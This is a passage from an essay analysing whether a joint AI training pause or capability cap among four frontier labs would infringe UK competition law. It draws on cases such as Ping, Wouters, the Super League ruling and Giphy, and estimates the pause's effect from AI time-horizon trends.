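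Keeping the promise creates a separate risk. Hua and Belfield think that joint research in which the trailing lab assists the leader is most likely to restrict competition when both are close to a finished product and few other capable rivals remain. This is roughly when OpenAI's promise is meant to apply. They acknowledge that preserving more competition makes the labs safer legally but does less to slow the race. They suggest that the labs cooperate early, leave enough strong competitors outside the arrangement, and move researchers into safety work instead of closing down a lab's development.

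A lab could also keep its promise by slowing its own research. Hua and Belfield think this may be unlawful if the lab is following a shared plan or tells the leader when and how it will slow down. An authority could then treat the promise and the slowdown as a single continuing infringement, which might increase the fine.

They were more worried about industry rules that forbid the release of dangerous research or products. They thought such a rule could be a restriction by object even if its purpose was legitimate. Companies could also abuse it to hold back a rival, because it is often unclear which research is dangerous. Less restrictive options include sharing the work with a trusted group or publishing it without the riskiest parts. The equivalent for the capability cap might be to sell the model that scores 80 only to vetted hospitals and security companies.

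### What novelty is worth

Novelty helped the paroxetine companies more with their fines than with liability. They argued for no fine, or only a token one, because nobody had told them that such deals were unlawful. The CAT disagreed, holding it was enough that they could not have been unaware that the agreements might restrict competition, even if they did not know they were breaking the law. It noted that some generic companies had turned down similar deals with another drug maker, Lundbeck, for that reason.

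But the CAT thought the CMA's 10% reduction for novelty and delay was much too low, and raised it to 40%. No EU or UK ruling had covered these deals when the companies made them, and even American law was unsettled. The investigation had also started about nine years after the settlements, when records were missing and memories had faded. With the larger reduction, and no separate fine on GSK for abuse of dominance, the total fell to £27.1 million.

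Labs could ask for a similar reduction, but they would probably not get all of it. The CMA is unlikely to wait nine years to investigate a pause they announced on social media. The CAT also pointed out that companies making such deals in future would have the paroxetine judgment as a warning. The labs' best precedent may be *Clearstream* (2004), in which the European Commission imposed no fine on a company that settles securities trades, because there was no earlier case law and public institutions were still debating what role such companies should play. The labs could make the same argument about AI, since officials in Washington and Brussels are still discussing how far labs should be allowed to cooperate.

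Even a generous reduction could leave a large fine. The CMA started with 21% of GSK's annual paroxetine sales of £67.1 million and multiplied the result by 2.5 for the length of the GUK agreement, which gave £35.2 million. The 40% reduction brought this down to £21.1 million. If the CMA used the same percentage for a lab with £500 million of relevant UK sales, the fine for a six-month pause would start at £105 million and fall to £63 million after the full 40% reduction. The fine for a three-year cap would start at £315 million, because the CMA can multiply the starting figure by the number of years.

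## Golf clubs, lawyers and sport: when a legitimate aim changes the result

The paroxetine companies had an obvious commercial reason for their deals, whereas the labs would say they were pausing for public safety. A legitimate aim has sometimes taken a restriction outside the prohibition altogether. Ping, which makes golf clubs, banned online sales because it wanted golfers to buy clubs that suited them, but that aim did not take its ban outside the prohibition. Dutch lawyers and the International Olympic Committee (IOC) succeeded under the legitimate-objective doctrine, which the labs would also hope to use.

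### Ping's ban on online sales

Ping sold its golf clubs through 1,200 authorised UK dealers. From the mid-2000s it banned them from selling its clubs on their websites, although they could still advertise the clubs there with prices. Ping thought that online sales would undermine custom fitting, in which a fitter spends 30 to 90 minutes measuring the golfer, recording a few swings and recommending a length, weight and angle of club. A dealer complained, and in August 2017 the CMA decided that the ban was a restriction by object and fined Ping £1.45 million.

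The CMA accepted that promoting custom fitting was a legitimate aim. Ping argued on appeal that an agreement with a "plausibly pro-competitive rationale" cannot be a restriction by object. That is close to the reading of the payment-card and paroxetine cases that would help the labs most. The Competition Appeal Tribunal's *Ping Judgment* (2018) rejected the argument. The Irish beef plan also had a plausible purpose, making the industry more efficient, and the European Court of Justice had called that purpose irrelevant. Whatever Ping hoped to achieve, the ban's objective was to stop online sales. The ban prevented dealers from competing for customers outside their own areas and gave them less reason to cut prices. The tribunal admitted that the result was "prima facie counterintuitive".

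Ping lost again in the Court of Appeal in *Ping Europe Ltd v Competition and Markets Authority* (2020). Lady Justice Rose held that a ban can be a restriction by object even if the company imposing it sincerely believes it improves quality. Ping's evidence of improvement was also weak. Its clubs had a somewhat higher fitting rate than the average for other brands, but it could not show that the ban was the reason.

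The labs have one advantage over Ping, which is that nobody has experience of AI pauses comparable to the experience of online sales bans that the Court of Appeal relied on in Ping's case. The European Court of Justice had already ruled on a total ban on online sales in *Pierre Fabre* (2011), where a French cosmetics company insisted that a pharmacist be present at every sale. But the Court of Appeal also noted its own earlier ruling that there is no absolute bar to treating a new kind of agreement as a restriction by object.

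In other respects the labs have a weaker case than Ping. Ping restricted only the dealers who sold its clubs, and no other manufacturer in the UK had a similar ban. Courts usually treat agreements between a supplier and its dealers more leniently than agreements between competitors.

The labs could also argue that the law has developed since the Court of Appeal's ruling, which came nine days before the European Court's paroxetine judgment and a few weeks before *Budapest Bank*. Advocate General Bobek had suggested that a possible pro-competitive rationale is enough to require an examination of effects, but Rose declined to assume that the European Court would agree. Even if a UK court adopted Bobek's suggestion now, the labs would still have to explain why safety is a *pro-competitive* rationale.

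### Where proportionality belongs

While deciding whether Ping's ban was a restriction by object, the CMA had also considered whether it was proportionate to its aim. The CAT thought this was the wrong stage, and set out three questions to be taken in order:

1. Is the restriction necessary for a legitimate dealer network to exist? If so, it falls outside the prohibition.
2. If not, does it restrict competition by object?
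3. If it does, does it qualify for exemption?

On this view, a court may consider at the first and third stages, but not at the second, whether the restriction goes too far. If it did so at the second stage, it would have weighed the benefits before it reached exemption. The CMA's mistake did not change the result, because the CAT found that the ban was neither necessary nor exempt.

The Court of Appeal was less confident that the CMA had made a mistake. In *Pierre Fabre* the European Court had mentioned objective justification in the same sentence as restriction by object. Rose said there was "as yet no bright line" between the three stages, and that it was for the European courts to draw one. The UK left the EU ten days later, so UK judges may now have to draw it themselves.

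A win at the first stage would end the case, so the labs would not have to prove all four conditions for exemption at the third. At either stage they would probably face the same test of necessity. The CAT asked whether Ping could have used a less restrictive measure without unacceptably compromising its aim. The CMA had to suggest alternatives, and Ping had to show why they would not work. The CMA proposed notices about fitting, menus for choosing a specification, a live chat service and a box for customers to tick. The CAT decided for itself whether these were good enough and gave Ping no extra latitude for its expertise.

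The CAT also decided for itself what Ping's aim was. Ping said that it wanted to "maximise" custom fitting, which would have ruled out any alternative that led to even slightly fewer fittings. The CAT held that the real aim was to "promote" fitting, because Ping allowed telephone sales, did not monitor fitting rates, and accepted that about 10–20% of customers would buy without a fitting.

A lab that said its aim was to eliminate the risk of catastrophe would risk the same treatment. During the six-month pause, the labs would still sell their existing models and could train new ones up to their old limits. A tribunal might conclude that they were trying to reduce the risk rather than eliminate it, and then ask whether a longer safety test before each release would reduce it about as well.

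### Dutch lawyers and Olympic swimmers

The legitimate-objective doctrine comes from the European Court of Justice's *Wouters v Algemene Raad van de Nederlandse Orde van Advocaten* (2002). Two lawyers wanted to go into partnership with accountants. The firms were Arthur Andersen and Price Waterhouse, according to the Court's press release, *The Netherlands rules prohibiting multi-disciplinary partnerships between members of the Bar* (2002). The Dutch Bar refused permission under a regulation it adopted in 1993.

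The Court found that the ban was liable to limit "production and technical development", as a pause would be. A joint firm could have offered clients a wider range of services, perhaps for less money. But the Court held that the ban did not infringe the competition rules. Dutch lawyers had to act only for their clients, avoid conflicts of interest and keep secrets. Accountants had to check their clients' accounts and give outsiders an honest opinion of them. The Bar was entitled to think that lawyers could not fulfil their duties properly in a firm that also checked clients' accounts.

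The Court applied the doctrine to sport in *Meca-Medina and Majcen v Commission* (2006). David Meca-Medina and Igor Majcen came first and second in a long-distance swimming race in Brazil in 1999, and both tested positive for nandrolone, an anabolic steroid. The limit was 2 nanograms per millilitre of urine, and their results were 9.7 and 3.9. They received four-year suspensions, later reduced to two years after experiments showed that eating boar meat could push an innocent person over the limit. They complained to the European Commission that the anti-doping rules restricted competition.

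Under the Court's test for such rules, a court looks first at their context and aims, then at whether the restriction is inherent in pursuing those aims, and finally at whether it is proportionate to them. Anti-doping rules are meant to keep sport fair and protect athletes' health, and they cannot work without penalties. The remaining question was whether the limit was too low. In the studies published at the time, the human body produced on average one-twentieth of the permitted amount, and the highest natural result was nearly a third below the limit. Most scientists had not yet confirmed the risk from boar meat. The Court therefore found no reason to think that the limit was too low, and held that later experiments could not make the Commission's decision unlawful.

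The labs could use this reasoning to defend the figure in their capability cap. If evaluators have tested 50 models and found dangerous abilities only in those that scored more than 75, a cap at 70 leaves a modest margin for error. If the dangerous abilities appear only above 90, the same cap is much harder to justify. The Court's approach would protect the labs if scientists later decided that the danger had been exaggerated, but it might not help them if most experts already disagreed with the figure when the labs adopted it.

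### Whether rivals can make rules for themselves

The rule-makers in these cases had different powers. A Dutch statute authorised the Bar to regulate lawyers. The Bar had to send new rules to the Ministry of Justice, and the government could annul them if unlawful or against the public interest. The IOC had no comparable statutory power, but it was the supreme authority of the Olympic movement. A company relying on the doctrine may therefore not need statutory powers, though both cases involved a body that set rules for a whole profession or sport.

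Four competing labs have no such role. They could point out that the European Court of Justice spoke of "agreements between undertakings" as well as decisions by associations, so the doctrine is not expressly limited to regulators. They could also cite a UK precedent, *Racecourse Association v OFT* (2005), in which the CAT accepted a necessity argument from commercial parties. It agreed that racecourses needed to negotiate jointly over media rights to create a new betting service. But the labs would be trying to keep a product off the market, unlike the racecourses, which were trying to launch one.

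The labs might also argue that someone has to make the rules. Felstead notes that Anthropic has acknowledged that no institution yet has the authority and technical ability to decide when a model is too dangerous. But this gap does not show that the companies whose products need regulating should fill it, and if they did, their customers and smaller competitors would have no vote on the rules.

A court would probably defer less to the labs than the European Court did to the Dutch Bar. The European Court asked only whether the Bar "could reasonably have considered" its ban necessary. The CAT refused Ping similar leeway, and the labs look more like Ping because they are commercial companies. A court might defer more to an independent body with its own technical staff.

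State involvement could also solve the problem. In *Wouters* the European Court of Justice said that a professional body's rules remain state measures, outside the competition rules for companies, if the state defines the public-interest criteria and keeps the final decision. The Dutch Bar did not meet this standard, because lawyers elected its governing bodies and the statute required only that its rules serve "the proper practice of the profession". A law that let labs agree on whatever they thought necessary for safety would probably have the same defect. If Parliament set the conditions for a pause and a minister decided whether to start or end one, the labs could help with the technical details at much less legal risk.

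### The Super League and the choice for a UK court

The European Court narrowed the doctrine on 21 December 2023. The main case concerned rules under which any new competition between clubs needed prior approval from football's governing bodies, FIFA and UEFA. This included the breakaway Super League that twelve leading clubs had announced in 2021. The Court held the rules unlawful, according to its press release, *The FIFA and UEFA rules on prior approval of interclub football competitions* (2023). Advocate General Rantos had advised a different result. He thought the rules restricted competition only by effect and that UEFA could justify them under *Wouters* and *Meca-Medina*, as *European Super League Company and the (New) Law of European Football* explains.

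The Court instead found a restriction by object, and held in *European Superleague Company* (2023) that the doctrine cannot justify one. It applied the same limit that day in *Royal Antwerp*, a case about quotas for home-grown football players. Companies whose agreement restricts competition by object must therefore rely on exemption. Wolters Kluwer's *Changing the law without admitting it* argues that this reversed the order of analysis, because a court must now ask first whether a restriction is by object. Previously, it could skip that question if the restriction passed the *Wouters* test.

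The change would be serious for labs whose pause restricted competition by object, because they would lose their only argument that a safety measure falls outside the prohibition.

The 2023 rulings do not bind a UK court, which would normally follow *Wouters* and *Meca-Medina*. Neither of those judgments expressly limits the doctrine to restrictions by effect. No UK court appears to have decided whether to adopt the limit introduced in 2023.

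The best argument for adopting the Super League ruling is that, under the beef case, courts already leave the legitimate aims of a restriction by object to the exemption stage. A UK judge could therefore treat the ruling as a clarification of existing law. This would also fit the CAT's view in *Ping* that a good aim does not prevent a finding of restriction by object.

The best argument against this is probably *API* (2014), an EU case. Italy had let a body made up mainly of hauliers' and customers' representatives set minimum charges for road haulage, supposedly to stop hauliers cutting corners on safety. Minimum prices are close to the most serious kind of restriction, but the European Court still considered the safety aim under *Wouters*. The safety justification failed because nobody had shown how higher charges would make roads safer, and because rules on driving hours and vehicle checks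 would protect people more directly. The labs could therefore argue that the doctrine was available in 2014 even for something very like price fixing, but they would have to show a more direct link to safety than the hauliers did.

A UK court would more likely than not follow the European Court, because the beef case supports the same result and departing from it would let rivals defend a serious restriction without meeting the conditions for exemption. A judge who sympathised with the labs could less controversially decide that the pause is not a restriction by object. The doctrine would then be available under either the old law or the new.

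### Two caps in sport

Two UK sports arbitrations show that a cap's legality depends heavily on what it limits. Neither decision binds the courts, and both predate the Super League ruling, but the tribunals applied ordinary competition law.

The first cap limited each of English rugby's top clubs to spending £7 million a season on senior players' pay, with some exceptions. Saracens, then the champions, exceeded the limit in three seasons and failed to disclose some payments. When the league brought charges in 2019, the club argued that the cap itself was unlawful. A panel chaired by Lord Dyson, a former senior judge, found that the cap did not restrict competition by object or effect. It fined Saracens about £5.4 million and deducted 35 league points. The cap was meant to keep clubs solvent and matches competitive. A league needs both, because a club cannot sell tickets without an opponent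 and will sell fewer if everyone knows who will win.

The second cap limited what football agents could earn. FIFA wanted national associations to adopt maximum fees between 3% and 10%, depending on whom the agent represented and the size of the deal. Several large agencies challenged the English Football Association's version, and in November 2023 an arbitral tribunal held that it would breach both the Chapter I prohibition and the ban on abuse of dominance. The rule-makers represented the game, which buys agents' services, and were capping what outsiders could charge, whereas the rugby clubs were only limiting their own budgets to keep a competition interesting. Football can also carry on well when agents negotiate their own fees.

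| | Rugby salary cap | Football agents' fee cap |
|---|---|---|
| What it limited | Each club's total spending on players | The fee for each deal |
| Main argument for it | Solvent clubs and closer matches | Protecting the game and agents' clients from excessive fees |
| Result | Stood | Fell |
| Closest AI equivalent | Equal limits on spending on computing power | A maximum price for chips or researchers |

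The rugby case fits AI labs poorly, because a lab can sell a model without well-matched rivals, and its customers would be happy for one lab to be far better than the rest. Labs that each agreed to spend no more than £2 billion a year on training could still cite the case to argue that the limit made the race more equal and left them free to compete on skill. That argument is weaker for a capability cap, which limits how good the product may be. Few people would say that a league promoted competitive balance by forbidding any team to score more than 30 points in a match, and the rugby salary cap left clubs free to play as well as they could.

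### Whether the labs mean what they say

The critics doubt that safety is the labs' only motive, or even their main one. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Dario Amodei's concern is genuine, but thinks it comes second to Anthropic's commercial ambitions. Anthropic was then ahead of its rivals and preparing to sell shares to the public, and Karpf points out that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the sale. He argues that every part of Amodei's plan would benefit Anthropic and that the company would revise any part that hindered it. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, go further and call the labs' request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse".

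Karpf is also sceptical of the embedded evaluators. He argues that they will depend on the lab for their income if it pays them well, and will soon apply for better jobs there if it pays them badly. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen's auditing of the energy company Enron. Arthur Andersen was also one of the firms that the Dutch lawyers had wanted to join, and the Dutch Bar's ban was meant to deal with a similar conflict of loyalties.

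Anthropic's decision in November to delay its next model is some evidence against the critics. The company probably lost something by delaying, and it did not wait for competitors to do the same. But the delay lasted only about six weeks, and one company's sincerity is little evidence that the other three are sincere.

The dispute over motive matters less in law than either side might think. Ping lost even though it was sincere, and the Olympic swimmers lost even though they alleged that the IOC was protecting its own economic interests. The European Court of Justice examined whether the rules went further than clean sport required, not how much the IOC cared about money. A court could treat the labs the same way, by looking for terms that help the labs but do little for safety. One example would be a limit based on each lab's past training, which preserves the current ranking. A ban on discounts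 during the pause would be a much worse example.

Sincerity helps more with the fine. The CMA greatly reduced Ping's fine, partly because the company genuinely wanted to promote custom fitting. The CAT then found that Ping had broken the law negligently rather than intentionally, and lowered the fine to £1.25 million, or £250,000 for each year of the infringement. Labs that were really trying to prevent a disaster could expect some reduction too, although they would find it harder to say they had not realised that an agreed pause might restrict competition.

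### Whether competition itself can be the danger

American law is unfavourable to the labs' basic argument. In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), the US Supreme Court rejected a safety argument for an ethical code that forbade engineers to discuss fees until a client had chosen one of them. The Court refused to consider whether competition was good or bad for engineering, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. It reasoned that an exception for dangerous goods and services would amount to repealing the Sherman Act. It also regarded safety as something customers can compare when choosing between offers.

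Some competition experts oppose weighing safety benefits against harm to competition. One contributor to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's survey thought the 1978 ruling arguably prevents authorities from doing so. The contributor added that authorities lack the expertise, and that accepting safety as a reason would invite companies to offer many others. Another warned of the "long history" of industries using safety as cover for anticompetitive standards.

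The labs' best reply is Felstead's point that the risks of frontier AI fall mostly on outsiders. Suppose a stronger model is worth an extra £1 million a year to a company that uses it, but its use adds a one-in-100,000 chance of an accident costing other people £1 trillion. The expected cost to them is £10 million. The company still wants to buy and the lab still wants to sell, because neither pays that cost. More competition between labs will not solve this problem and may make it worse, since a lab that holds the model back loses the sale.

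The argument is sound economics, but the engineers could have made a version of it, since a collapsing bridge also kills people who never hired an engineer. The Supreme Court still rejected their defence. AI differs mainly because the possible losses are larger and there is less other protection. Bridges have to meet building codes, and an engineer's insurer can compensate the victims of most accidents. No equivalent code yet exists for frontier models, and no insurer could cover a loss of £1 trillion. These differences are a good reason for a government to set limits, but a weaker reason to let the labs choose the limits themselves.

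Under UK law, the labs can argue that a pause or cap protects people outside the market. In *Wouters*, the European Court of Justice considered the sound administration of justice as well as the interests of lawyers' clients, so the doctrine can take account of such people. Section 9 is less suitable because it mainly concerns benefits to the product's users.

If a UK court followed the Super League ruling, it could therefore find a pause to be a restriction by object without ever properly considering the people the pause was meant to protect.

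## Measuring harm to innovation: the Giphy merger and a worked six-month pause

If a UK court decided that the six-month pause was not a restriction by object, the CMA, or a subscriber suing for damages, could still try to prove that it restricts competition by effect. In a price-fixing case they would start with the invoices, but a pause might leave the price of every existing model unchanged, and the models that customers missed would not exist.

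### What the CMA would have to prove

A safety measure can restrict competition by effect, as the CAT found in 2019 in a dispute about Network Rail's safety checks on suppliers. But to prove a restriction by effect, the CMA would have to do more than in an object case, starting with defining the market.

A market consists of the products that customers treat as reasonable substitutes. The usual test is whether a single company that controlled all of them could profitably raise prices by 5–10%, or would lose too many customers. For AI, the main difficulty is deciding whether to include open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. If they belong in the same market as the four labs' models, the labs' combined share is smaller and the pause looks less harmful.

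Open-weight models probably belong in the same market as closed ones for some customers and not for others. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judged that two open-weight models, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, could do many of the coding and agentic tasks that had produced most of Anthropic's growth. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the dividing line at jobs that would take a person about eight hours. Either kind of model is good enough for shorter jobs, but open models take on longer ones about four months after closed models do. A law firm that wants contracts summarised therefore has plenty of choice, but a software company that wants to leave an agent working on a two-day job has much less, and a court might treat the hardest work as a separate market.

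The CMA also considers market power, which it defines to include the ability to profitably keep innovation below the competitive level for a period of time. If the labs could stop training larger models for six months without losing many customers, that would be evidence of market power. Their combined market share would be well above the 10% threshold, but the CMA accepts that exceeding it creates no presumption of harm, so it would still have to show a likely and appreciable effect compared with the counterfactual.

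### The counterfactual in the card-fee case

The most useful UK judgment on counterfactuals is the Supreme Court's *Sainsbury's Supermarkets Ltd v Visa Europe Services LLC and others* (2020). Retailers had sued Visa and Mastercard over interchange fees, the same kind of fee as in *Budapest Bank*. Each card scheme set a default fee that applied unless two banks agreed on a different fee. Suppose a shop pays its bank £1 on a £100 sale, and 80p of that covers the interchange fee. The shop can bargain only over the other 20p.

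The lower courts reached conflicting results, partly because they made different assumptions about what would have happened without the default fee. Slaughter and May explains that the Court of Appeal assumed there would be no default fee and that the customer's bank could not set a fee after the purchase. The customer's bank would then have had to hand over the full £100.

According to slides published by the Competition Law Association, the schemes replied that this world was no more competitive than the real one, because the shops' banks would compete just as hard over their own margin in both. They also saw no "magic" in a fee of zero. The Supreme Court disagreed, because the default fee set a minimum for the price that shops paid, and without it they could have bargained over the whole price. According to UKSC Blog's *Case Comment*, the five judges were unanimous, and the retailers won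 on every ground but one.

An agreement can restrict competition by removing one important element of it. The card schemes lost even though banks went on competing over the remaining 20p. Labs might likewise argue that during a pause they could compete as hard as ever on price, speed and features, but they would not be competing on the size of the next model, which is also important.

Earlier in the litigation, Visa had also argued that a scheme forced to give up its fees while its rival kept them would enter a "death spiral" as banks moved to the rival. The labs have a similar fear about pausing alone. The Court of Appeal still ruled for the retailers, and the schemes did not take the death spiral argument to the Supreme Court.

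The case was easier in one respect than an AI case would be, because the European Court had already examined Mastercard's fees and the Court of Appeal thought it was bound by the counterfactual used in that ruling. A court considering a pause would have to work out for itself what four labs would have trained without it.

### How to show that innovation has suffered

The closest guidance is the CMA's chapter on joint research. It applies only by analogy to an agreement not to train, but it explains what the CMA would look for.

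The CMA wants to protect what it calls dynamic competition. A company invests in a new product because it hopes to win sales, and the companies already in the market improve theirs because they fear it will succeed. Customers therefore benefit from the investment before the new product arrives, and to some extent even if it never does. The CMA does not expect research agreements focused on innovation to affect existing prices much. It looks instead at the speed of innovation and the quality and variety of future products, so the labs could not defend themselves by showing that their prices had not changed.

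The CMA considers how close the research is to a product launch, because the outcome of early research is less certain. It also counts competing projects. If enough outsiders are working on something similar, an agreement between a few companies is unlikely to do much harm.

In the CMA's example of the two component makers, the CMA saw a likely restriction of competition even though the companies expected their joint prototype to reach the market in under a year instead of about 18 months. This was partly because the agreement let both companies avoid a race to be first. A pause would also let four labs avoid a race, but without bringing any product to market sooner.

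Much of the evidence would come from the labs' own files, such as chip orders, training schedules and revenue forecasts for the next model. Suppose a lab's managers wrote in January that they needed a new model by April because a rival was about to launch one. If they moved the deadline to October after signing the agreement, the CMA would have a good example of lost dynamic competition without needing much economic analysis.

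### Giphy's unfinished advertising business

The best UK example of harm to innovation comes from merger control. In May 2020 Meta, then called Facebook, bought Giphy, which runs a searchable library of GIFs (short looping images). It paid $315 million plus $85 million in restricted stock, according to Brick Court Chambers' *Redacted reasons, the Carltona principle and dynamic competition* (2022).

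Giphy had begun selling advertising in the United States. Companies such as Pepsi paid for their GIFs to appear prominently in searches, through a product called Paid Alignment. Giphy sold no advertising in the UK, but the CMA found that it had been considering expanding abroad, including to the UK. Meta had nearly half of the UK display advertising market, and it ended Giphy's advertising business at the time of the merger.

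In November 2021 the CMA ordered Meta to sell Giphy. According to the Competition Appeal Tribunal's summary, the CMA found that the merger harmed competition between social media services, because Meta could restrict its rivals' access to Giphy's GIFs, and harmed competition in UK display advertising "from a loss of dynamic competition". The advertising finding is the useful one here, because no British advertiser had paid more or lost a service it was using.

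Giphy might well have failed in Britain, but the CMA's merger guidelines treat the effort to enter a market as valuable in itself. The CMA had to show that the merger would more likely than not lead to a substantial lessening of competition, but not that Giphy would more likely than not have become a successful advertising company, which is much harder to prove.

The CAT upheld this finding in June 2022 and had "no hesitation" in calling it lawful, according to Privacy International's *Meta Platforms v Competition and Markets Authority*. Meta won only on a procedural point about confidential passages that the CMA had withheld from it. The CMA therefore had to reconsider the case, and it reached the same conclusion in October. Meta later sold Giphy for $53 million, which suggests either that Giphy had never been much of a threat or that it had lost value during its three years under Meta.

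Harm to innovation would be easier to show for the four labs than it was for Giphy. Giphy was a small company with an unproven product, whereas each lab already sells AI models, has the money and chips to train better ones, and has done so repeatedly. If the possible loss of Giphy's advertising was enough to show that harm, the loss of four frontier training programmes would seem to be more than enough.

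### How far the merger reasoning carries over

One good reason not to apply Giphy directly to Chapter I is that the CAT was carrying out a judicial review. It asked whether the CMA had acted lawfully and rationally, not whether it agreed with the CMA. In a Chapter I appeal the CAT decides the merits itself, as it did with Ping's aims and alternatives, so a finding that survived review in a merger case might not survive a full appeal.

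The legal rules also differ. Merger control is forward-looking, and the CMA can block or undo a deal that "may be expected" to lessen competition. A Chapter I finding means that companies have already broken the law, and it usually brings a fine. The civil standard of proof applies in both, but a tribunal may want firmer evidence before it punishes companies for the absence of a product that might never have worked.

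Duration matters more when assessing the pause's effects than when deciding whether it restricts competition by object. A merger removes a competitor permanently, whereas the labs would still be separate companies after six months, with the same researchers and perhaps more ideas. Giphy supports the view that competition can suffer before a product exists, but it therefore gives little guidance on how long the loss must last to be appreciable.

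However, the CMA also uses dynamic competition in its Chapter I guidance, so it considers the concept useful beyond merger cases. A merger may at least combine skills or cut costs, which a bare agreement to stop training does not do.

### The six-month pause in numbers

The size of the loss can be estimated roughly from published trends. METR, an independent evaluator, measures the length of software task, in skilled human time, that a model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the doubling time of these "time horizons" at about 3.6 months, and the best public models at up to 27 hours. If all progress at the four labs stopped for six months, they would forgo a factor of

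2^(6/3.6) ≈ 3.2

Their customers would still have a model that handled 27 hours of work, when they could have had one that handled about 86 hours, or roughly two working weeks.

But other companies would keep developing their models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared models on an index of benchmark results. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, which a closed model had first reached 93 days earlier. If Kimi's developer kept improving at the same pace, it would catch up with the paused labs about halfway through the pause and then overtake them.

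| Months into the pause | Best model if nobody had paused | The four labs | Best outsider | Shortfall for customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27 hours | 27 hours | 15 hours | None |
| 3 | 48 hours | 27 hours | 27 hours | 1.8 times |
| 6 | 86 hours | 27 hours | 48 hours | 1.8 times |

For a customer willing to switch, the outsider stops the shortfall from growing after the third month, so it stays at about 1.8 times instead of reaching 3.2. The shortfall continues after the pause ends, until a developer catches up with where the best model would otherwise have been.

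These figures depend on a constant doubling time. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation tried, although the horizons were much less certain. If the doubling time were 10% longer or shorter, the growth lost to the pause would be a factor of between about 2.9 and 3.6. Mozilla's September fit gives closed models a much longer doubling time of 5.5 months, which would reduce the factor to 2.1.

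It could also be higher, because progress may be speeding up. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) cites METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models at about twice the historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. If horizons began to double every 2.4 months, a six-month pause would forgo a 5.7-fold increase in them.

The calculation assumes that the pause stops all improvement, but under the agreement the labs could still improve their existing models. If larger training runs account for half of the doublings, the labs would lose a factor of 1.8 by the end of the pause, not 3.2, and the outsider would need longer to catch them. The calculation also ignores the time between training and release. Customers might notice nothing for the first few months, while the labs released models they had already trained, and then face a gap in releases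 that began just as the pause was ending.

The outsider's three-month lag is also an average, and the lag varies widely between models. It comes from a general index, not from time horizons, and it grows between releases. Kimi was 64 days behind when its developer released the weights in November, and Raschka's other examples range from 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B to 175 for Amazon Ergo. The lag is measured against public models, so the labs may have been further ahead in private. Mozilla reaches a similar estimate with a different method. It finds that open models are behind by a factor of 1.74 but double every 3.9 months, so they would need about 3.1 months to catch up if the frontier stopped moving.

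This would be little help to some customers. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found a lag at least as long as the pause, so a company that buys AI to find security flaws might see no outsider catch up before the pause ended. A bank that would not use a Chinese model, even on its own servers, might prefer Amazon Ergo, the best American alternative. Ergo was 177 days behind on 3 December, so it would catch up only about a week before the pause ended.

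The most doubtful assumption is that followers keep progressing at the same speed when the leaders pause. Followers can learn from the leaders' published methods, train on the output of the leaders' models and use those models to write code, so they might slow down when no new models appear. If their progress halved, they would need all six months to catch up. They could also speed up, since the pause would give them a good chance to win customers. A court would want evidence from the followers, such as their chip orders and hiring plans, before relying on either possibility.

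If outsiders catch up quickly, the labs can reasonably argue that their pause had little effect on competition. But the pause would also have done little for safety, because someone else would be selling models as capable as the ones the labs had agreed not to train.

### What a time horizon does not measure

A model that can handle tasks 3.2 times as long is not worth 3.2 times as much to its users, many of whom never give it a task longer than an hour. METR's headline figure is also the length of task that a model completes only half the time, and someone who has to check every answer may gain little from a model that fails half of its long tasks.

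*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that such measures reflect real work very poorly. Using data on how OpenAI and Google employees use AI, Naam found that at an 80% success rate, horizons extrapolated from benchmarks were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. If Naam is right, customers would lose much less from a pause than the table suggests.

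Each doubling also doesn't represent the same amount of technical progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and found that tasks that take a person 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rises fairly steadily with each doubling of task length. The example starts at 27 hours, so it avoids the range where difficulty barely changes, but few tasks that long have been available to check whether the steady rise continues.

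To prove an infringement, the CMA would need to show that the effect was appreciable, but not put a monetary value on it. A delay of several months in a product that businesses buy largely for its capability would probably meet that test. A claimant seeking damages would need a figure. Suppose the next model would be worth an extra £15 a month, after any price increase, to each of a million UK subscribers. A six-month delay would cost them £90 million in total. If the model had only a two-in-three chance of appearing, a court might award £60 million, though experts would argue at length over both inputs.

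### Why a two-day delay is not the harm

The labs might cite a much smaller number. Lifland, whose AI Futures Project forecasts AI development, reported that Anthropic's six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though he thought this was a slight underestimate. A defence lawyer could argue that a two-day delay harmed no one.

The estimate concerns when AI will become dangerous, which depends on the whole field and especially on how quickly AI comes to do its own research. Anthropic did not stop that research. But a particular lab's customers care about when its next model goes on sale. A business that would have saved £10,000 a week by using the model loses £60,000 if the model arrives six weeks late, even if the date when AI becomes dangerous does not change.

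The estimate is also for one lab postponing one run. If four labs stopped together for six months, far fewer competitors would be left to make up the difference.

Two more estimates show that the length of a restriction is only loosely related to its effect. Lifland expected a much shorter restriction, a 14-day wait before each new model could help with AI research, to postpone two automation milestones by about two and four weeks if labs used it throughout. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same project's model of AI progress and found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months. Yet a waiting period need not delay sales at all, because a lab could sell a model while waiting to use it for research. That makes it much more attractive under competition law than a pause on training, since it would do more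 to slow the dangerous part while depriving customers of less.

A lab that cannot use its best model for research will probably improve its products more slowly later, but the harm to customers would be indirect and harder for the CMA to prove.

### What might have happened without the agreement

All the numbers so far are based on the assumption that the labs would have carried on as normal without the pause. The labs could try to show that this assumption is wrong.

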